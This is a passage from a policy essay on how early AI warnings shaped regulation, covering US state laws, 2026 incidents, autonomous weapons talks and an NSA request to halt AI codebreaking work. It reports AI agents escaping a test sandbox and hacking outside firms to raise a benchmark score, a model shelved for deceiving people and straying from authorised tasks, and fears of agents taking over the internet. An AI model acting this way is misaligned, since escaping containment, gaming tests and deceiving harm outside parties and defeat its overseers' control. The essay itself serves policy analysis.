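| SB 53, California | Signed September 2025 | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | No | Yes |
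| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026, in effect from January 2027 | No | Yes, with audits from 2028 |

Amodei, an insider, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates turned to asking for transparency because, before AI's effects were visible, policymakers were hard to persuade and good rules were hard to design. These early difficulties fit Collingridge's dilemma. His explanation also implies that the later laws passed partly because their supporters had lowered their demands, so a count of successful warnings that included these laws would overstate the effect of timing.

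Developers now want these laws made national. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a developer's blueprint from June 2026 to write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a "surgical" override that would still let states regulate matters such as child safety. It also asks for regular risk reports and independent evaluation. A national disclosure law would be easier for companies to follow than fifty different ones, but it could also become the limit on what they are required to do.

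### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, warnings that AI might escape its developers' control had to rest on theory or staged experiments. On 21 July that year, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its training because of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the next month that it could have acted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

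A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. It said that the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

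The 2023 signers asked laboratories to stop immediately. The 2026 signers had far more evidence and far more influence over the companies, but they asked only for the means to slow down later if that proved necessary.

The alarm had started before the July incident, so the incident cannot explain all of this. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself, which included a call for a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before, and that sceptics saw the warning as business strategy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the same month for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The incidents played no part in the California and New York laws,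 which came the year before, and the Institute for Security and Technology's account shows that Illinois's bill was already pending in June.

The incidents did change what some of the most powerful people in the industry were prepared to say. In September Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement, and gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and Amodei thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

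- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In November he turned this into an outline for legislation that adds mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

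Amodei's critics came from opposite sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust the leading company to set the pace. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank, and adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

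A limit can work even when its supporters have selfish motives. DuPont expected to profit from a limit on CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. Karpf's point about punishment is harder to answer, and Amodei seems to have moved towards it, since a government that can block training can do more than observe. Congress has so far passed none of this.

### What the companies and the White House did

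Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is the sort of monitoring Collingridge wanted, and it worked before the public was exposed to the model. But this was one company's decision. No law required it, and the next chief executive could decide differently. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

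The next day Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A week later the White House still showed little interest in regulation, according to Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*.

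Supporters of waiting for visible harm can fairly say that four or five months is too short a test. The Montreal agreement came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The July incident was also a weaker case of visible harm than the ozone hole. Nobody was hurt, as Amodei concedes, and the damage was small. Like the deaths at the Bayway lead plant, the incident exposed a danger close to the one people were warning about, but companies could treat it as a separate and solvable problem. A developer can secure its test environments better and keep building more capable agents.

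### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons offer a second test, because campaigners modelled their effort on the successful push to ban blinding lasers. An alliance of human rights and disarmament groups launched a campaign for a pre-emptive ban in 2013, and states took up the question that year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the laser ban. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Later that year Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued to diplomats that both weapons offended the public conscience, that both could spread cheaply to terrorists and repressive governments, and that states could ban either without touching useful civilian technology.

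The organisation wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" and hoped for a treaty within one or two years of formal negotiations. Crootof argued at the same time that some armed forces already had them. Since the 1990s, Israel had sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar and dives into it without further orders. So the campaign may have begun at the middle stage while its leaders believed it was at the early one. The two sides also could not agree on which weapons they were discussing.

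Armed forces developed autonomous weapons while the talks went on. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been used in Libya the year before, although they did not establish that the drones had chosen any target autonomously. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have built drones that can finish an attack alone. Each improvement in jamming makes autonomy more useful, and no similar development increased the military usefulness of blinding lasers.

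When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse such use too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva finally agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that states left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

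The laser campaign went from a first draft to a treaty in nine years. The campaign against autonomous weapons took thirteen years to reach the start of drafting, in the same forum and with some of the same campaigners and many of the same arguments. Starting early did not make up for these weapons' greater military value. The late breakthrough gives some support to the view that governments respond when they see a weapon used, but the states that use autonomous weapons most are resisting a binding text, as they did with landmines.

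### A request from the codebreakers

The fastest restraint in the record came from an intelligence agency, and the public learned of it only afterwards. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and told the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its secrets, asked them to stop this work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report with unnamed sources, says that Anthropic has held off since October, that Google's work stopped in November, and that OpenAI has paused too.

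On 5 December the two companies published a joint reply (Anthropic, 2026). They announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also implicitly disagreed with the agency by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is unclear whether every company stopped.

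The NSA is also considering draft rules that would let it see any significant codebreaking result first and require industry researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One difficulty for the agency is that Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind.

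This warning avoided the urgency gap because a mathematician can confirm a flaw in a code without exploiting it. The companies could therefore prove to the NSA that the danger was real before anyone was harmed. No one can do the same for the danger of an AI that seizes power, or of a mirror bacterium. The request also suited the NSA, which made it and which breaks codes itself. A rule that gives the agency the first look at new attacks lets it control the knowledge without destroying it, much as Szilard gave the Admiralty control of his patent.

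The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security without elaborating. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the United States already restricts frontier AI more than its published laws suggest, though outsiders cannot tell how often or on what grounds.

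### Who wanted the limit?

The record on AI best fits the view that the kind of technology, and its value to those who would have to give it up, matter more than when the warning comes. The American government acted within months when AI threatened government secrets. It has offered a voluntary accord to people who fear that AI will escape human control, though they have been warning for much longer. Both concerns reached the government in 2026, when the same companies were equally entrenched, so timing cannot explain the difference.

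The view that early warnings speed development comes second. Altman's email is about as direct as such evidence gets, and the examples of DeepMind and Anthropic also support the view. But it applies only to people who had the skill or money to build the technology and who heard a warning without any proposal for stopping them.

Supporters of waiting can correctly point out that every binding AI law arrived after the public had begun using chatbots, but most of those laws require only disclosure. No government has yet publicly forbidden a company to train a more capable model because of what the model might do. The record does not refute the case for early limits either, since almost nobody asked for one while the field was still small, and SB 1047 failed only because the governor vetoed it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes laboratories that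 can now alter global security faster than states can design rules for them. A government that accepts this view would have to write the rule before it sees the model. The wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline is one of the few proposed rules of this kind.
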